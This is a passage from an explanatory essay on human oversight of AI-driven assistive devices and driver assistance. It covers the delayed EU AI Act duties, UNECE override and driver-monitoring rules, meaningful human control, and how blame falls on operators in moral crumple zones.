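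The article does not apply to any device yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these products include medical devices. But the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body must assess the device before sale.

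The woman's arm could be exempt from Article 14 even after 2028. A manufacturer that sells the first unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI intended solely for functions such as user assistance or convenience. If the arm's software is only a component, the Act might cover the filter that keeps hot coffee away from her face but not the assistance policy that decides which cup she gets. If the software counts as a medical device in its own right, the Act would cover both. The Commission may also relax particular duties where a product's own safety law protects people equally well.

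Exoskeletons for factory workers will probably count as machinery, which the Omnibus moved out of the AI Act's full regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, also for 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws too, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

For driver assistance, UNECE's regulation makes the driver responsible for the car at all times and forbids the system from limiting the driver's ability to intervene. An override is any action on the brakes, accelerator, transmission or steering that temporarily intervenes in the assistance. According to the regulation, drivers watch less closely as a system gets better, and the car must check whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. The regulation also states that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered.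 A driver who is daydreaming with both hands on the wheel can satisfy the monitor and still be unready to act.

UN negotiators have been considering whether to relax one of these checks, the request to hold the wheel. An April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let cars skip these requests at up to 130 kilometres per hour on motorway-like roads. At that speed, a car travels 36 metres further for each additional second the driver takes to get their hands back on the wheel. Fully self-driving cars come under separate UN rules adopted in June 2026, which officials expect to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under those rules, manufacturers must provide evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, rather than rely on an attentive driver.

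The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2021 on implanted brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation. This nonbinding guidance covers laboratory testing and clinical study design. A company could include conflict trials in such a study. The guidance does not cover an arm that reads brain signals through a cap on the scalp, although its user faces the same risk of getting the wrong cup.

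*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who warns that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". Article 14 gives an overseer the right tools, but the overseer must still be able to use them in time. It also assumes that somebody has assigned a person to oversee the system. A hospital can do that, but a woman who uses the arm at home has only herself and whatever safeguards the manufacturer built in.

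### Meaningful control and misplaced blame

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer a broader standard with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

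The standard allows control without constant steering. If the arm reliably brings water because the woman is thirsty and withholds coffee because it is too hot, it tracks her reasons even though she commands none of its motors. But the relevant reasons may also come from a designer or an institution. An arm in a care home might withhold coffee after six because the staff want residents to sleep. It would then be under meaningful human control, but the woman would not be its effective controller. Tracking is also harder to measure than control over a cup, because an experimenter has to know people's reasons as well as their choices.

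Tracing means identifying who understood the system well enough to answer for it. In the Tempe case, Uber's engineers had chosen to rely on the operator while their software delayed braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had failed to watch the road, but others had designed her job, which required one person to monitor a car that almost never needed her to intervene.

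The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warned of this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, the source of the phrase that Douer and Meyer use. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A rule that keeps the driver responsible at all times can have the same effect if the car gives the driver too little time to act. An override button can make this worse, because after an accident the manufacturer can say the operator could have pressed it.

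A record of each event would help assign blame fairly. The new UN rules require self-driving cars to store safety-relevant data. If the woman's arm recorded her command, the software's command, the machine's share of control and the moment of every jaw clench, an investigator could tell whether she had tried to stop the arm before it scalded her carer, and whether it could still have stopped in time. The record would also contain her brain signals at every meal, so she should have a say in who may read it.
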